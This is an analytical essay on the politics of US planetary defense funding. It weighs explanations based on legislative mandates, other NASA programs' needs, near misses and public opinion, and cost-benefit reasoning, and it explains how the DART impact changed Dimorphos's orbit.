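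The 2005 goal was unusually easy to audit because it specified what to count, how many to find and by when. The auditors used it in their 2025 report as their example of a well-written goal. They contrasted it with a goal from NASA's own planetary defense strategy, to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation," which is too vague for anyone to show that NASA missed it. They found little or no way to measure progress on four of the strategy's eight goals. NASA officials agreed that many of the goals were ambiguous.

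One of those four was to improve how NASA organizes planetary defense, and NASA has made much less progress on it. The strategy lists 42 tasks. In December 2024 the coordination office had an acting head, and its asteroid search had an acting manager. By May 2025 the office was back to one full-time civil servant.

In September 2023 the office proposed a more senior rank for its head and two new positions, a deputy and an executive officer. NASA's science leaders discussed the plan with the office in March 2024 but had taken no action by January 2025. One official told the auditors that the division wanted to raise the head's rank, but that other positions were ahead in the queue.

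A numerical target in law may partly explain why the telescope advanced while staffing, which had no such target, stalled. But a billion-dollar telescope also has contractors, engineers and astronomers who want it built, and an extra administrator in Washington has hardly any such supporters.

DART, the deflection test, is harder to reconcile with the mandate view. The 2005 act made "mitigation" of the hazard one of NASA's purposes, but its only numerical target was for finding asteroids, which a deflection test did nothing to meet. Yet DART accounted for most of the growth in the budget between 2016 and 2019 and launched in November 2021, while the telescope that NASA needed to meet the target has still not launched. If mandates had determined the spending, NASA would probably have built the telescope first.

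The mandates therefore explain the purpose of NASA's surveys much better than the timing of the funding. The 2005 act gave NEO Surveyor its purpose and probably helped the idea survive three defeats. But it did not get NASA or the White House to request enough money, and Congress did not provide it without a request.

The act's influence may also fade once NASA meets the goal. The annual reports that Congress required in 2022 will end when NASA reaches 90 percent, and auditors will no longer have a missed target to cite. The goal does not cover objects smaller than 140 meters, such as the one that flattened Siberian forest in 1908.

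## The view that the money came when it served other aims

Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society argues that planetary defense received more money when it became useful for something else NASA or Congress wanted. Dreier made this argument in 2019, in the article that supplies most of the early budget figures, and expanded it in 2023 for a planetary defense conference in Vienna.

He compared, year by year, close approaches and impacts, instructions from Congress, and the amount the president requested for the asteroid search. The requests did not track Congress's instructions, so he read the explanations NASA sent Congress when the agency asked for more money. He also interviewed Thomas Zurbuchen, who ran NASA's science programs while engineers were building DART.

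He drew six lessons:

1. Close approaches and impacts lead to new policy.
2. New policy does not guarantee money.
3. Most of the growth in funding came from NASA's own requests.
4. NASA asked for more when the work helped a better established part of the agency.
5. Planetary defense could not beat scientific missions in a competition for money.
6. A lot depended on individual champions inside NASA and in Congress.

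The slow funding of the 2005 mandate and NEO Surveyor's losses in science competitions support two of these lessons. The claims that NASA drove the growth, and that it did so to benefit other programs, are harder to establish.

### Asteroids as a destination for astronauts

In 2009 NASA's Constellation program aimed to return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. A review committee called the plan unsustainable and proposed a more flexible one, which might include a visit to a near-Earth asteroid. The White House canceled Constellation in its budget request for fiscal year 2011. The Office of Management and Budget said the program was over budget and behind schedule, and had drawn money away from robotic exploration and science.

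The same request included the fivefold increase for the asteroid search. NASA told Congress that the asteroids it found "may be destinations and resources for our exploration of the solar system." A few months later, President Obama's space policy set the goal of sending astronauts to an asteroid by 2025. A crew would need an asteroid they could reach and return from, and a bigger search would give NASA more candidates.

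But NASA also gave a more obvious reason. A blog post, *Update on NASA FY2011 budget and NEO funding* (2010), quotes the science directorate's explanation that the extra $16 million a year would speed up the search for objects less than 1 kilometer across. NASA planned to go through archived images from an infrared telescope, collect data from the Air Force's Pan-STARRS survey, keep two planetary radars running, and work out what it needed to know about an asteroid to deflect it. Nearly all of this would have made sense even without a plan to send astronauts to an asteroid.

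The National Research Council's report on the hazard also came out in early 2010, with examples of what a larger budget could achieve. Dreier accepts that it helped. Because the report and the new plan for astronauts came at about the same time, we cannot separate their effects by timing alone.

Congress held up the money because it had not agreed on a budget for 2011, a delay unrelated to asteroids. NASA was operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level. In February 2011 the search was still getting about $6 million a year, according to *NASA FY2012 Budget and NEO Program* (2011), and the White House asked for the increase again. The Office of Management and Budget's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, the NASA chapter of the 2012 budget, confirms that the White House still intended to send astronauts to an asteroid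 in the following decade.

By the 2014 request NASA had a different plan, the Asteroid Redirect Mission. A robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon, and astronauts would visit it there. NASA asked Congress to double the asteroid search budget, partly to find a suitable target for this mission.

This is Dreier's strongest example. An asteroid 140 meters across weighs millions of tons, so any asteroid a spacecraft could tow to the Moon would be far too small to count toward the 2005 mandate. NASA therefore had no reason under the mandate to look for such a small asteroid, but it needed to find one for the Asteroid Redirect Mission to go ahead.

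### DART and a laboratory in Maryland

Congress started adding money for DART in fiscal year 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed the mission. It did so through the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany spending bills. These lack the force of law, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) notes, but agencies usually follow them. The statement for 2018 provided $66 million for near-Earth object observations, and a Senate report specified that this included DART (AIP).

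The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed the mission. In 2017 it was finishing the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that studies the Sun, and had no other planetary mission of its own to build. Dreier thinks this probably explains Congress's sudden interest. He later added that the laboratory had sought support from Congress and NASA, and that Maryland's members of Congress were the likely source of the money.

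The evidence for this view is circumstantial, but committees rarely say that they are funding a spacecraft to protect jobs in one state. When members of Congress did explain their support, they cited safety. A House committee wanted to add $10 million for NEOCam, the California-run telescope that became NEO Surveyor. The committee acknowledged that the telescope might produce slightly less science than its rivals but wrote that "the trade-off for the defense of the planet is worthwhile" (AIP).

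DART had other uses inside NASA. The agency wanted to test a new ion engine, and by 2017 engineers had made it the spacecraft's main engine. They later went back to conventional propulsion but kept the ion engine on board as a demonstration, although it had complicated the design. Dreier argues that the project used such demonstrations to win allies at other NASA centers.

He also reports that DART appealed to NASA's new science leadership because it was cheap and quick, and because it fit their idea of what the agency owed the public. The last reason is hard to call an ulterior motive, since some of the people who approved DART apparently did so because they thought NASA should protect people from asteroids.

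The whole mission cost $324.5 million, according to The Planetary Society's *Cost of the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) mission*. Development and launch cost $308 million, including $68.8 million for the rocket. Operations and data analysis cost the other $16.5 million.

### How DART changed an asteroid's orbit

NASA wanted to know whether a spacecraft could hit a small asteroid at high speed and how much the collision would change the asteroid's motion. Its DART spacecraft weighed 580 kilograms and struck the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometers per second, according to Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026). Neither Dimorphos nor its companion Didymos threatened Earth.

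NASA chose a pair of asteroids for DART because the result would be much easier to measure. A small push barely alters a lone asteroid's orbit around the Sun, but Dimorphos circles Didymos about twice a day, so even a slight change in its orbit soon becomes noticeable (BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026)). DART hit Dimorphos head-on and slowed it, so it dropped into a tighter orbit that takes less time to complete.

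Thomas, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, measured the change from the ground. Didymos supplies about 96 percent of the pair's light, but the total dims slightly whenever one asteroid passes through the other's shadow. Astronomers had timed these eclipses for years, so they knew to within half a second that Dimorphos took 11 hours, 55 minutes and 17 seconds to complete an orbit before the impact.

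Radar detected Dimorphos about 12 hours after the impact, and the data suggested that its orbit took 36 minutes less than before, give or take 15. Astronomers detected another eclipse 29.5 hours after the impact, which had thrown up so much bright debris that they had expected to wait perhaps several days. After two weeks of observations, two separate methods both showed that the orbit was 33 minutes shorter, give or take one.

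DART's managers had aimed to shorten Dimorphos's orbit by at least 73 seconds (Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*). If the spacecraft had only buried itself in the asteroid, the orbit would have shortened by about 7 minutes. The rest of the change came from debris, which pushed Dimorphos the other way as it flew off backward, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Some simulations had predicted a change of more than 40 minutes, so the result was well above the mission's minimum but within the range scientists thought possible.

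The orbit shortened by about another 30 seconds over the following weeks, and it is unclear why. According to *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system cannot explain the evolution* (2025), the gravitational pull between the asteroids and the debris does not account for the change.

To plan a real deflection, engineers need to know how much the debris added. They use the momentum enhancement factor, β (beta), which is the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means that the debris made no difference, and a β of 2 means that it doubled the push. Leaving aside the exact directions of the impact and the debris, the formula is:

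β = (asteroid's mass × its change in speed) / (spacecraft's mass × its speed)

Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos*, used the shortened orbit to calculate that Dimorphos had slowed by 2.7 millimeters per second. No one had measured its mass, so their estimate of β (the momentum transferred to Dimorphos divided by the spacecraft's momentum) depended on its assumed density. If Dimorphos was as dense as Didymos appeared to be, β was about 3.6. Over the full range of plausible densities, the expected value ran from 2.2 to 4.9.

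More recent work points to the low end of that range. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, found that Dimorphos has a density of about 1,540 kilograms per cubic meter, much less than Didymos. A sphere 151 meters across with that density has a mass of about 2.8 billion kilograms, which gives:

β ≈ (2.8 billion × 0.0027) / (580 × 6,100) ≈ 2.1

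In *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same value, 2.13, without assuming a mass. They simulated the debris until it matched pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and from a small Italian spacecraft that flew past minutes after the impact. In their representative simulation, debris moving faster than 1 meter per second made up 4 percent of the ejected mass but supplied 71 percent of the extra push.

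The debris roughly doubled DART's effect, so a planner who had relied on the estimate of 3.6 would have sent too small a spacecraft or sent it too late. Other asteroids may respond differently, since Dimorphos seems to be a loose pile of rubble.

DART also shortened the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by 0.15 seconds, NASA reported in March 2026. This was the first time people had measurably changed a natural object's orbit around the Sun. Volunteer astronomers helped detect the change by recording 22 occasions on which the asteroid passed in front of a star. At 0.15 seconds per orbit, it would take nearly 6,000 years to build up the seven minutes that turn a hit on Earth into a miss. But Didymos makes up more than 99 percent of the pair's mass. If DART had hit a lone asteroid like Dimorphos on the same path, the seven minutes would have built up in about 30 years.

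Hera, the European spacecraft now at the asteroids, has found that the impact dug a very wide crater and left Dimorphos tumbling. Before the impact, Dimorphos kept the same face toward Didymos, as the Moon does toward Earth. Hundreds of previously unknown boulders surround the pair, so Hera's controllers will have to take care as they move it closer. They plan to bring it within about 13 kilometers in December 2026 and release two small satellites in January 2027, one of which will use radar to look inside an asteroid for the first time (Gibson (2026), in *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact*). Hera should also measure the mass of Dimorphos, which would make β much more certain.

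### How much the argument explains

Dreier bases his argument on three increases at one agency in one country. He chose them because funding rose, then looked for other aims that the work had served. If astronauts, jobs in Maryland and engine tests all count as other aims, it would be hard to find a successful federal program that served none. A fairer test would include cases where planetary defense could have served other aims but was not funded. NEOCam may be one, because NASA turned it down more than once even though it would have brought work to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, though that laboratory may have needed the work less than the one in Maryland did.

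NASA's explanations to Congress are also weaker evidence of motive than they seem, because an agency asking for money will mention whatever the president currently cares about. NASA may have wanted to find more asteroids for its astronauts to visit, or people who already wanted a bigger search may have seen that the astronaut program gave them a better argument. The connection helped in either case, but in the second it helped only because they had a proposal ready.

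Dreier's employer, the Planetary Society, also uses his argument in its lobbying. Its *Day of Action Deep Prep*, which prepares members to meet their representatives in Congress, lists his article as reading. A campaigner has some reason to prefer an explanation that yields a strategy over one in which luck played a large part. But his conclusion is unflattering to campaigners, since it implies that getting a law passed achieves little on its own. Readers can check his budget figures but not his judgments about motive.

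DART is some evidence against Dreier's claim that the growth came from NASA, because it was the main reason Congress gave the program more than the White House had requested in 2017 and 2018. But NASA also played a part. Dreier's table shows $6.4 million for DART in 2016, when the program received exactly what the White House had requested, and the mission had a formal list of requirements by September 2016.

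Congress got DART started, but NASA's later formal requests for money to build it covered most of the cost. DART received $63.5 million before fiscal year 2019, about a fifth of its final cost. That money paid for much of the design work. DART finished its concept study in mid-2017 and its preliminary design in mid-2018, according to eoPortal, a reference site on space missions. For fiscal year 2019, the White House requested $90 million.

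The end of the Asteroid Redirect Mission is a better test. In their 2017 bill, House appropriators refused to fund the mission's development (AIP's *FY17 Appropriations Bills*), and in March 2017 the Trump administration announced plans to cancel it (SpaceNews). If funding for the asteroid search had depended on that mission, it should have fallen back toward its pre-2014 level of $20 million.

Planetary defense funding more than doubled between 2017 and 2019. Most of the increase was for DART, so it is weak evidence of support for the asteroid survey. But apart from a dip in 2018, the survey's budget did not fall, and in 2024 it was still at about its 2014 level. The money NASA won partly for the Asteroid Redirect Mission has continued for years after the mission ended.

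Another program's needs may explain how the asteroid search first got its money, but not why the funding continued. Programs tend to keep their funding because officials usually start from what a program received the year before. NASA also gave planetary defense its own line in the planetary science budget in fiscal year 2018, just after the White House had given up on the Asteroid Redirect Mission.

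NASA founded its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, before Congress had added any unrequested money for DART. The agency had therefore begun to treat planetary defense as a lasting responsibility before it had a spacecraft to build. Dreier's 2023 account wrongly dates the office to 2019, when DART's budget was at its height, which makes the office look like a product of the mission.

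NEO Surveyor, which will cost roughly five times as much as DART, fits the argument least well, because no astronaut mission depended on its results. Dreier attributes its funding to the separate budget that planetary defense had by then. If he is right, a program may need to serve other people's aims only until it has its own budget.

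## The view that near misses and public support drove the spending

Orders from Congress and the needs of other NASA programs do not explain why politicians were thinking about asteroids in the first place. Something may have scared them. Congress ordered its first asteroid studies the year after an asteroid passed close to Earth. A House committee asked for a catalog of large objects in the year a comet hit Jupiter, and the 140-meter goal became law the year after astronomers discovered Apophis. Looking for asteroids is also popular with voters. On this view, politicians funded the work because the public was worried.

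### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that people in government tend to overlook a problem until a disaster, a powerful symbol or their own experience draws their attention to it. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* used a narrower definition of a focusing event and compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

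Birkland (2018) points out that a focusing event mostly helps people who already have a proposal, because it makes their arguments more persuasive. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes such events as opening a "window of opportunity" for new policy, but adds that their effects vary over time and across fields. Because attention fades, and Congress has to fund a program every year but pass a law only once, we might expect focusing events to produce laws more easily than budgets.

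Asteroids fit the definition awkwardly. Most of the events that alarmed people harmed nobody, although a near miss can still reveal a danger, and the one that injured people happened in Russia. The 1998 films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* count only under Kingdon's broader definition.

### What followed each event

| Event | Policy that followed | Money that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989: the asteroid Asclepius passes close to Earth | 1990: Congress orders two studies | No sustained search until 1998 |
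| 1994: Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter | 1994: a House bill asks for a catalog of large objects | No sustained search until 1998 |
| 1998: two films about impacts | 1998: NASA adopts the 90 percent goal | $3 million to $5 million a year |
| 2004: astronomers discover Apophis | 2005: Congress sets the 140-meter goal | Requests stay near $4 million until early 2010 |
| 2013: an asteroid explodes over Chelyabinsk | 2014: a House bill repeats the 140-meter goal | The next new request is $0.5 million lower |
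| 2025: 2024 YR4 appears to threaten Earth | 2025: a House subcommittee holds a hearing | The next request is 3 percent above 2024 funding |

Some new policy followed every event within about a year, but a large increase in funding did not. The Planetary Society's *How Planetary Defense Grew More Than 4000% in 15 Years*, the slides for Casey Dreier's 2023 conference talk, summarizes the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding."

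Even the links to policy are less certain than the table suggests. In 1990, the year of the first studies, scientists identified the crater in Mexico from the impact that killed the dinosaurs, which may have impressed Congress more than Asclepius did. NASA adopted its 1998 goal 13 days after *Deep Impact* opened and about six weeks before *Armageddon* did, but the House science committee had been asking for such a search since 1994. The alarm over Apophis peaked in the last week of December 2004, when astronomers briefly put the odds of an impact in 2029 at nearly 3 percent. Dana Rohrabacher had already introduced the first version of the bill that set the 140-meter goal, so the scare did not inspire the idea, though it may have helped the second version pass.

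The table also leaves out events that led to no new law or larger budget request. Astronomers rediscovered the large comet Swift-Tuttle in 1992, and Congress passed no law in response. In December 2018 a large fireball exploded over the Bering Sea. SpaceNews reports that clouds would have hidden it from anyone below, and researchers found satellite pictures of it only later. The White House's next request for planetary defense was $150 million, the same as the year before.

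Even the budget increase requested just after the Chelyabinsk explosion may not have been a response to it. The explosion happened in February 2013, and that spring the White House asked Congress to double the asteroid search budget to $40.5 million. But Dreier reports that officials had settled on the figure before the explosion. He cites no document for this, though the following year's request supports him. Officials had months to think about Chelyabinsk before they drew up that request, and they asked for $40 million. The request did not rise until fiscal year 2016.

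Chelyabinsk may still have helped the increase get through Congress. Congress provided the full amount on time, whereas most of the increase requested for 2011 came late. The earlier delay had nothing to do with asteroids, so the comparison is rough, but few members would have wanted to oppose an asteroid search so soon after Chelyabinsk.

A defender of this view could say that a year or two is too short a test. If Apophis helped pass the 2005 act, and the act gave the NEO Surveyor telescope its purpose, then Apophis was partly responsible for a telescope that NASA agreed to build 14 years later. That may be true, but the explanation is almost impossible to refute over so long a period, because some alarming asteroid will always have appeared in the decade or so before a budget increase.

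### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated it to be 40 to 90 meters across, about the size of the object that flattened Siberian forest in 1908. The calculated chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 soon passed 1 percent and reached 3.1 percent on February 18, 2025, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). A few days later, new observations reduced that chance to practically zero.

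The odds can rise like this even when an asteroid is going to miss. Early observations leave a wide band of places where it might be on the date of the possible impact. If the Earth lies inside a band 100 times its width, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1 percent. If new observations narrow the band to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 percent. When the band becomes narrow enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Until then, the rising figure looks to the public like a growing danger.

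Once the odds passed 1 percent, NASA formally notified other federal agencies and two international groups, a procedure it had never used before. One group was made up of astronomers who could make further observations, and the other of space agencies that would plan a response. NASA's acting administrator chaired a meeting with officials from other agencies, many of whom were in their first weeks under a new president and needed the situation explained.

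Politicians noticed too. On February 14 Jared Isaacman, the president's nominee to lead NASA, wrote that planetary defense seemed "disproportionately underfunded." On May 15 a House subcommittee held a hearing on NASA's asteroid strategy. The House Science Committee's background paper for the hearing, *From Detection to Deflection*, cites NASA's reports on both 2024 YR4 and Chelyabinsk. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, used Chelyabinsk to show the danger of asteroids approaching from the direction of the Sun, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. George Whitesides, a California Democrat and former NASA official, called it "a very reasonable question" whether the agency should spend more.

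But much of the hearing was about avoiding cuts. The White House had just proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47 percent, and Democrats on the committee warned that the agency would lose expertise. Nicky Fox, who runs NASA's science programs, said NASA had looked for partners to help send a spacecraft to Apophis before its close pass in 2029, but had found no way to do so without a large sum of its own money, which it did not have.

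The detailed request for 2026 came out about three months after the scare. In it, the White House proposed a small increase for planetary defense, all of it for NEO Surveyor, and less money for the surveys that find and track objects like 2024 YR4.

Congress eventually gave NEO Surveyor more than the White House had requested and rejected the White House's plan to end OSIRIS-APEX, the mission to Apophis. These decisions are the only sign that 2024 YR4 may have affected funding, and they are weak evidence because Congress was restoring most of NASA's science budget at the time, including funding for missions unrelated to asteroids.

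Spending is also part of the reason people know about near misses. Without telescopes searching for asteroids, nobody would have known about Apophis or 2024 YR4. New telescopes will probably cause more such scares as they find more asteroids, and the public may grow used to them.

### What Americans tell pollsters

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has twice asked Americans, "How would you rate each of the following priorities for NASA's space efforts?" One of the nine items was "monitoring asteroids and other objects that could potentially hit the Earth." *Majority of Americans Believe It Is Essential That the U.S. Remain* (Funk and Strauss, 2018) and *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) report the results.

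| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Should be a top priority | 62% | 60% |
| Important but lower priority | 29% | 30% |
| Should not be too important | 7% | 7% |
| Should not be done | 2% | 2% |
| Adults surveyed | 2,541 | 10,329 |
| Margin of error (percentage points) | 2.7 | 1.5 |

The small drop in support for asteroid monitoring is within the margin of error. Asteroid monitoring moved from second place to first because climate monitoring fell from 63 percent to 50 percent. Between the two surveys, NASA built DART and used it to change an asteroid's orbit, but this seems not to have affected how highly people rated asteroid monitoring.

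Support crosses party lines. In 2023, 64 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans, including people who lean toward each party, called asteroid monitoring a top priority. It also requires little knowledge of what NASA does. Among the third of respondents who had heard nothing about the agency in the past year, 53 percent still called monitoring a top priority.

A differently worded poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found similar support, with two-thirds of respondents saying that monitoring asteroids, comets and other threats from space was very or extremely important (VOA News' *Americans to NASA*). But wording can change the results a great deal. Only 12 percent told Pew that sending astronauts to the Moon should be a top priority, while 69 percent of the 1,021 adults Ipsos (2026) polled in April 2026 said landing astronauts there was at least somewhat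 important. Ipsos did not ask about asteroids, so its poll can't show whether 2024 YR4 changed anyone's mind.

People can favor a program without basing their vote on it, and asteroid policy does not seem to have decided any election. Pew's respondents could call asteroid monitoring a top priority without giving anything up. Pew did not ask whether they would pay more tax for it or vote against a representative who cut it.

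NASA's priorities have often been at odds with public opinion, as Scientific American notes. Its current program to send astronauts to the Moon is costing tens of billions of dollars, though it would receive very little if voters' rankings determined the budget. Planetary defense, by contrast, was receiving about $150 million a year in 2022, according to Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*. The Pew results also begin eight years after the White House first proposed a large increase for the asteroid search, so they cannot show whether public opinion had shifted beforehand.

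### What changes people's minds

Melamed, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Impact*, tested which arguments make people want to spend more. In February 2023 they surveyed 1,481 people in the United States and 1,490 in the United Kingdom through online platforms. Half of the respondents called themselves liberal and only a fifth conservative, so overall support in the sample may not match that of either country.

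Each respondent read one of five short texts about planetary defense, assigned at random. One mentioned only protection from asteroids. The other four each added that the work would help the space industry, raise the country's prestige, produce technology with military uses, or take money from other programs. Respondents then said whether they wanted more or less funding.

Overall, 53 percent wanted to keep funding at its current level, 35 percent wanted more and 12 percent wanted less. Among the Americans, 40 percent wanted more. Many people who think asteroid monitoring should be a top priority may therefore be content with what the government already spends on it.

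The texts made little difference. On a five-point scale, the economic argument raised support by 0.14 points and the military argument by 0.09, after the researchers adjusted for respondents' backgrounds and other views about space. Neither effect was statistically significant when they adjusted only for country, which is arguably the better test because random assignment should already have made the groups similar. In that test, the prestige argument lowered support by 0.11 points, with an especially large drop among very conservative Americans.

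People cared more about how a government would deflect an asteroid. In a second experiment, each respondent rated three imaginary missions from 1 to 5. A mission that several countries launched early, using a spacecraft to ram the asteroid, scored about 4.0. The score fell by 0.56 if one country acted alone, by 0.59 if it launched late and by 0.65 if it used a nuclear explosive. Any two of these drawbacks, but no single one, brought the score below the midpoint of 3.

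Some of the support rests on an exaggerated idea of the risk. When asked about the chance of an asteroid impact in their lifetime, more than half of respondents did not choose the lowest option, less than 1 percent. Those who gave higher estimates tended to want more spending. People who had seen more films about impacts were also slightly more supportive (a correlation of 0.17), but people who already care about space may watch more of these films.

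Melamed and colleagues also asked respondents to divide an imaginary disaster budget at the start and end of the survey. On average, respondents gave planetary defense about 10.5 percent at first and about 3 percentage points more at the end. They may have learned something from the survey, or answering 20 questions about asteroids may simply have made the subject seem more important. Five months after DART hit its target, 70 percent of the American respondents had never heard of the mission.

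### Whether support protects a budget

In a 2021 interview quoted by Popular Science, Lindley Johnson, who then led NASA's planetary defense office, said the program had about the right level of resources and added, "Our challenge will be to keep it there." Public support may be more useful for protecting the budget than for increasing it, because members of Congress can cite it when they object to a cut. At the May 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Mike Haridopolos, quoted Pew's 60 percent figure in his opening remarks.

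The 2023 budget gives some support to this view. NASA requested only $40 million for NEO Surveyor, less than a quarter of what the project needed. Republicans on the House science committee wrote to NASA's administrator to complain, and Congress provided $90 million. As members of the opposition party, the Republicans had their own reasons to criticize the agency, so they may not have been responding to public support. Congress more than doubled the request, but the extra money was not enough to prevent the telescope's costly delay.

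Public support has helped the surveys less, even though Pew's respondents ranked monitoring asteroids first. Inflation has been reducing the real value of the survey budget since 2014. No president had to propose that cut and Congress never voted on it, so supporters had nothing to campaign against.

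## The view that the United States gained enough to pay alone

One explanation from economists is that the United States paid to protect everyone because the safety of its own citizens was worth more than the full cost. An asteroid could kill a great many Americans, the country could afford to look for one, and no other country was doing much about the threat. This explanation doesn't depend on a frightening event or an ally inside NASA.

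Several researchers have estimated the search's cost per life saved. Their figures support this view for large asteroids, but much less clearly for the smaller ones, on which NASA now spends most of its planetary defense money.

### When one country will pay for everyone

Asteroid deflection is an example of what Jack Hirshleifer called a best-shot good. Barrett calls these goods "single best efforts" in *Why cooperate?*, a 2007 book on global public goods, and writes that countries can supply them "unilaterally or minilaterally," meaning alone or in a small group. Anomaly mentions satellite navigation as a less dramatic example in a 2009 review with the same title. The United States paid for GPS, and anyone with a phone can use it.

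Suppose that no other country is going to act. Let B be what protection is worth to one country, and C the cost of the entire mission. The country gains by paying alone if:

B > C

The benefit to everyone else does not appear in this condition, so a purely selfish government could end up protecting billions of foreigners.

The condition is stricter than it looks. The world as a whole gains whenever the total benefit to all countries exceeds C. But Americans are only about 4.3 percent of the world's people. If every life counts equally and the danger is the same everywhere, the total benefit has to be more than 23 times the cost before the United States gains by paying alone. A mission worth ten times its cost to humanity would fail the American test. (The American share of the economic damage would probably be larger, since the country produces about a quarter of the world's output.)

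A country that would gain enough to pay for a mission alone may still not pay. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion and is worth $5 billion to each of two countries. A country that pays comes out $4 billion ahead, while a country that lets the other pay comes out $5 billion ahead. Each would rather pay than go unprotected but would prefer that the other pay. Anomaly expects governments to undersupply such goods for this reason.

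The country with the most to gain also does not have to be the one that pays. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) analyzed a contest in which only the best effort within the attacking group counts. In some stable outcomes, the attackers who valued winning most left the work to someone who valued it less.

Waiting for someone else to pay to deflect an approaching asteroid would be expensive. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense*, which draws on a 2017 exercise with an imaginary asteroid, notes that the United States could decide to launch a deflection mission alone, but that a later mission costs more and has worse consequences if it fails. An early mission, however, carries a greater chance that the asteroid would have missed anyway.

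### What it cost to find the large asteroids

Newberry estimated the cost per life saved of the search for asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometers, using a simple formula:

cost per life saved = cost / (P × D × A)

P is the chance of an impact in the next century, judged without any knowledge from the search itself. D is the number of deaths an impact would cause, and A is the chance that advance warning would avert them. Newberry puts P at 1 in 5,000, D at 1.9 billion and A at 1 in 20, with a total cost of $600 million:

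$600 million / (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) ≈ $31,600

The United States would get only part of this benefit. If Americans made up 4.3 percent of the victims, the cost per American life saved would be about $730,000.

Governments compare such figures with the value of a statistical life, the amount they will spend on safety for each death they expect to prevent. Newberry gives a typical figure of about $9 million. The American road safety agency most recently used about $14.2 million, according to the Darden School of Business at the University of Virginia. The search for large asteroids was therefore well worth its cost to the United States, even counting only American lives.

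The weakest number in the calculation is the 1 in 20 chance that warning would avert the deaths. Newberry calls it a placeholder, chosen because there was little evidence on how well anyone could deflect a large asteroid or survive its effects. But even if the chance was only 1 in 250, the search was worth its cost at $9 million per life, counting only Americans.

Newberry's death toll may be too high. Combined with Newberry's odds, it implies an average of 3,800 deaths a year over the long run. A NASA team's 2003 estimate, quoted in a review for potential donors (Open Philanthropy, 2013), was closer to 1,000. By then, astronomers had lowered their estimate of the number of large asteroids and raised their estimate of the size needed to cause a global disaster. Using the NASA figure would raise the cost per American life saved to about $2.8 million, still well below what the government pays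 elsewhere.

Americans also might not die in proportion to their share of the world's population. Most deaths after a large impact would probably come from failed harvests, and a rich country that exports food might lose a smaller share of its people than a poor country that imports it.

The $600 million is too high for a different reason. It almost certainly includes DART, which Newberry never mentions. Newberry took the figure from Casey Dreier's budget history. Dreier's figures show $485 million for planetary defense from 2008 to 2019, with $161.5 million going to DART and $323.5 million to surveys and other work. Adding $3 million to $5 million for each year from 1998 to 2007 brings the cost of the search to about $370 million at most, which would cut the cost per American life to roughly $450,000.

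Even that figure includes the cost of work on smaller asteroids. Newberry also cites an estimate that the search had cost only $70 million by 2013. Open Philanthropy notes that astronomers had found 93 percent of the asteroids over 1 kilometer by September 2011. Nearly all the benefit in the formula therefore came from that first $70 million. On this basis, each life saved cost about $3,700 worldwide, or $86,000 if we count only Americans.

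Newberry made a second estimate, for asteroids of 10 kilometers or more. It assumes a 1 in 1.5 million chance of an impact in a century, a 1 percent chance that the impact would cause human extinction, and 100 trillion future lives lost if it did. The result is about $18,000 per life, which Newberry treats as tentative because nobody knows whether such an impact would kill everyone. This estimate does little to explain the American budget, since almost all the beneficiaries would be born long after today's members of Congress have died, and most would not be American.

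The case for finding the last few large asteroids is much weaker. Newberry estimates that this would cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved. But that figure leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning would avert the deaths, which the first estimate included. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life worldwide and $35 million per American life. So the United States had an excellent selfish reason to find the first 90 percent of the large asteroids but has hardly any to look for the rest.

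### Whether the new telescopes are worth their cost

Barrett told Econ Focus that medium-size asteroids are a much bigger risk than the giant ones in films, because there are more of them. Asa Palley, a decision analyst at the Darden School, and four colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the *Management Science* study *Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*.

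They built a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice a government could make and each event that might follow. The tree has more than 200 branches, covering an asteroid's size, whether a telescope finds it in time, where it hits and how much damage it does. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the chance of that outcome. Multiplying each outcome's losses by its chance and adding the results gives the expected losses, which can be calculated with and without a new telescope.

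In the model, asteroids over 500 meters pose less of a threat in total than those of 140 meters or less. Astronomers have already found almost all of the larger ones. The team estimates that there are about 150,000 of the smaller ones, and astronomers have located hardly any of them. Warning matters because a government that learns of an asteroid less than a year before impact can do little to stop it, and even an evacuation takes time to organize.

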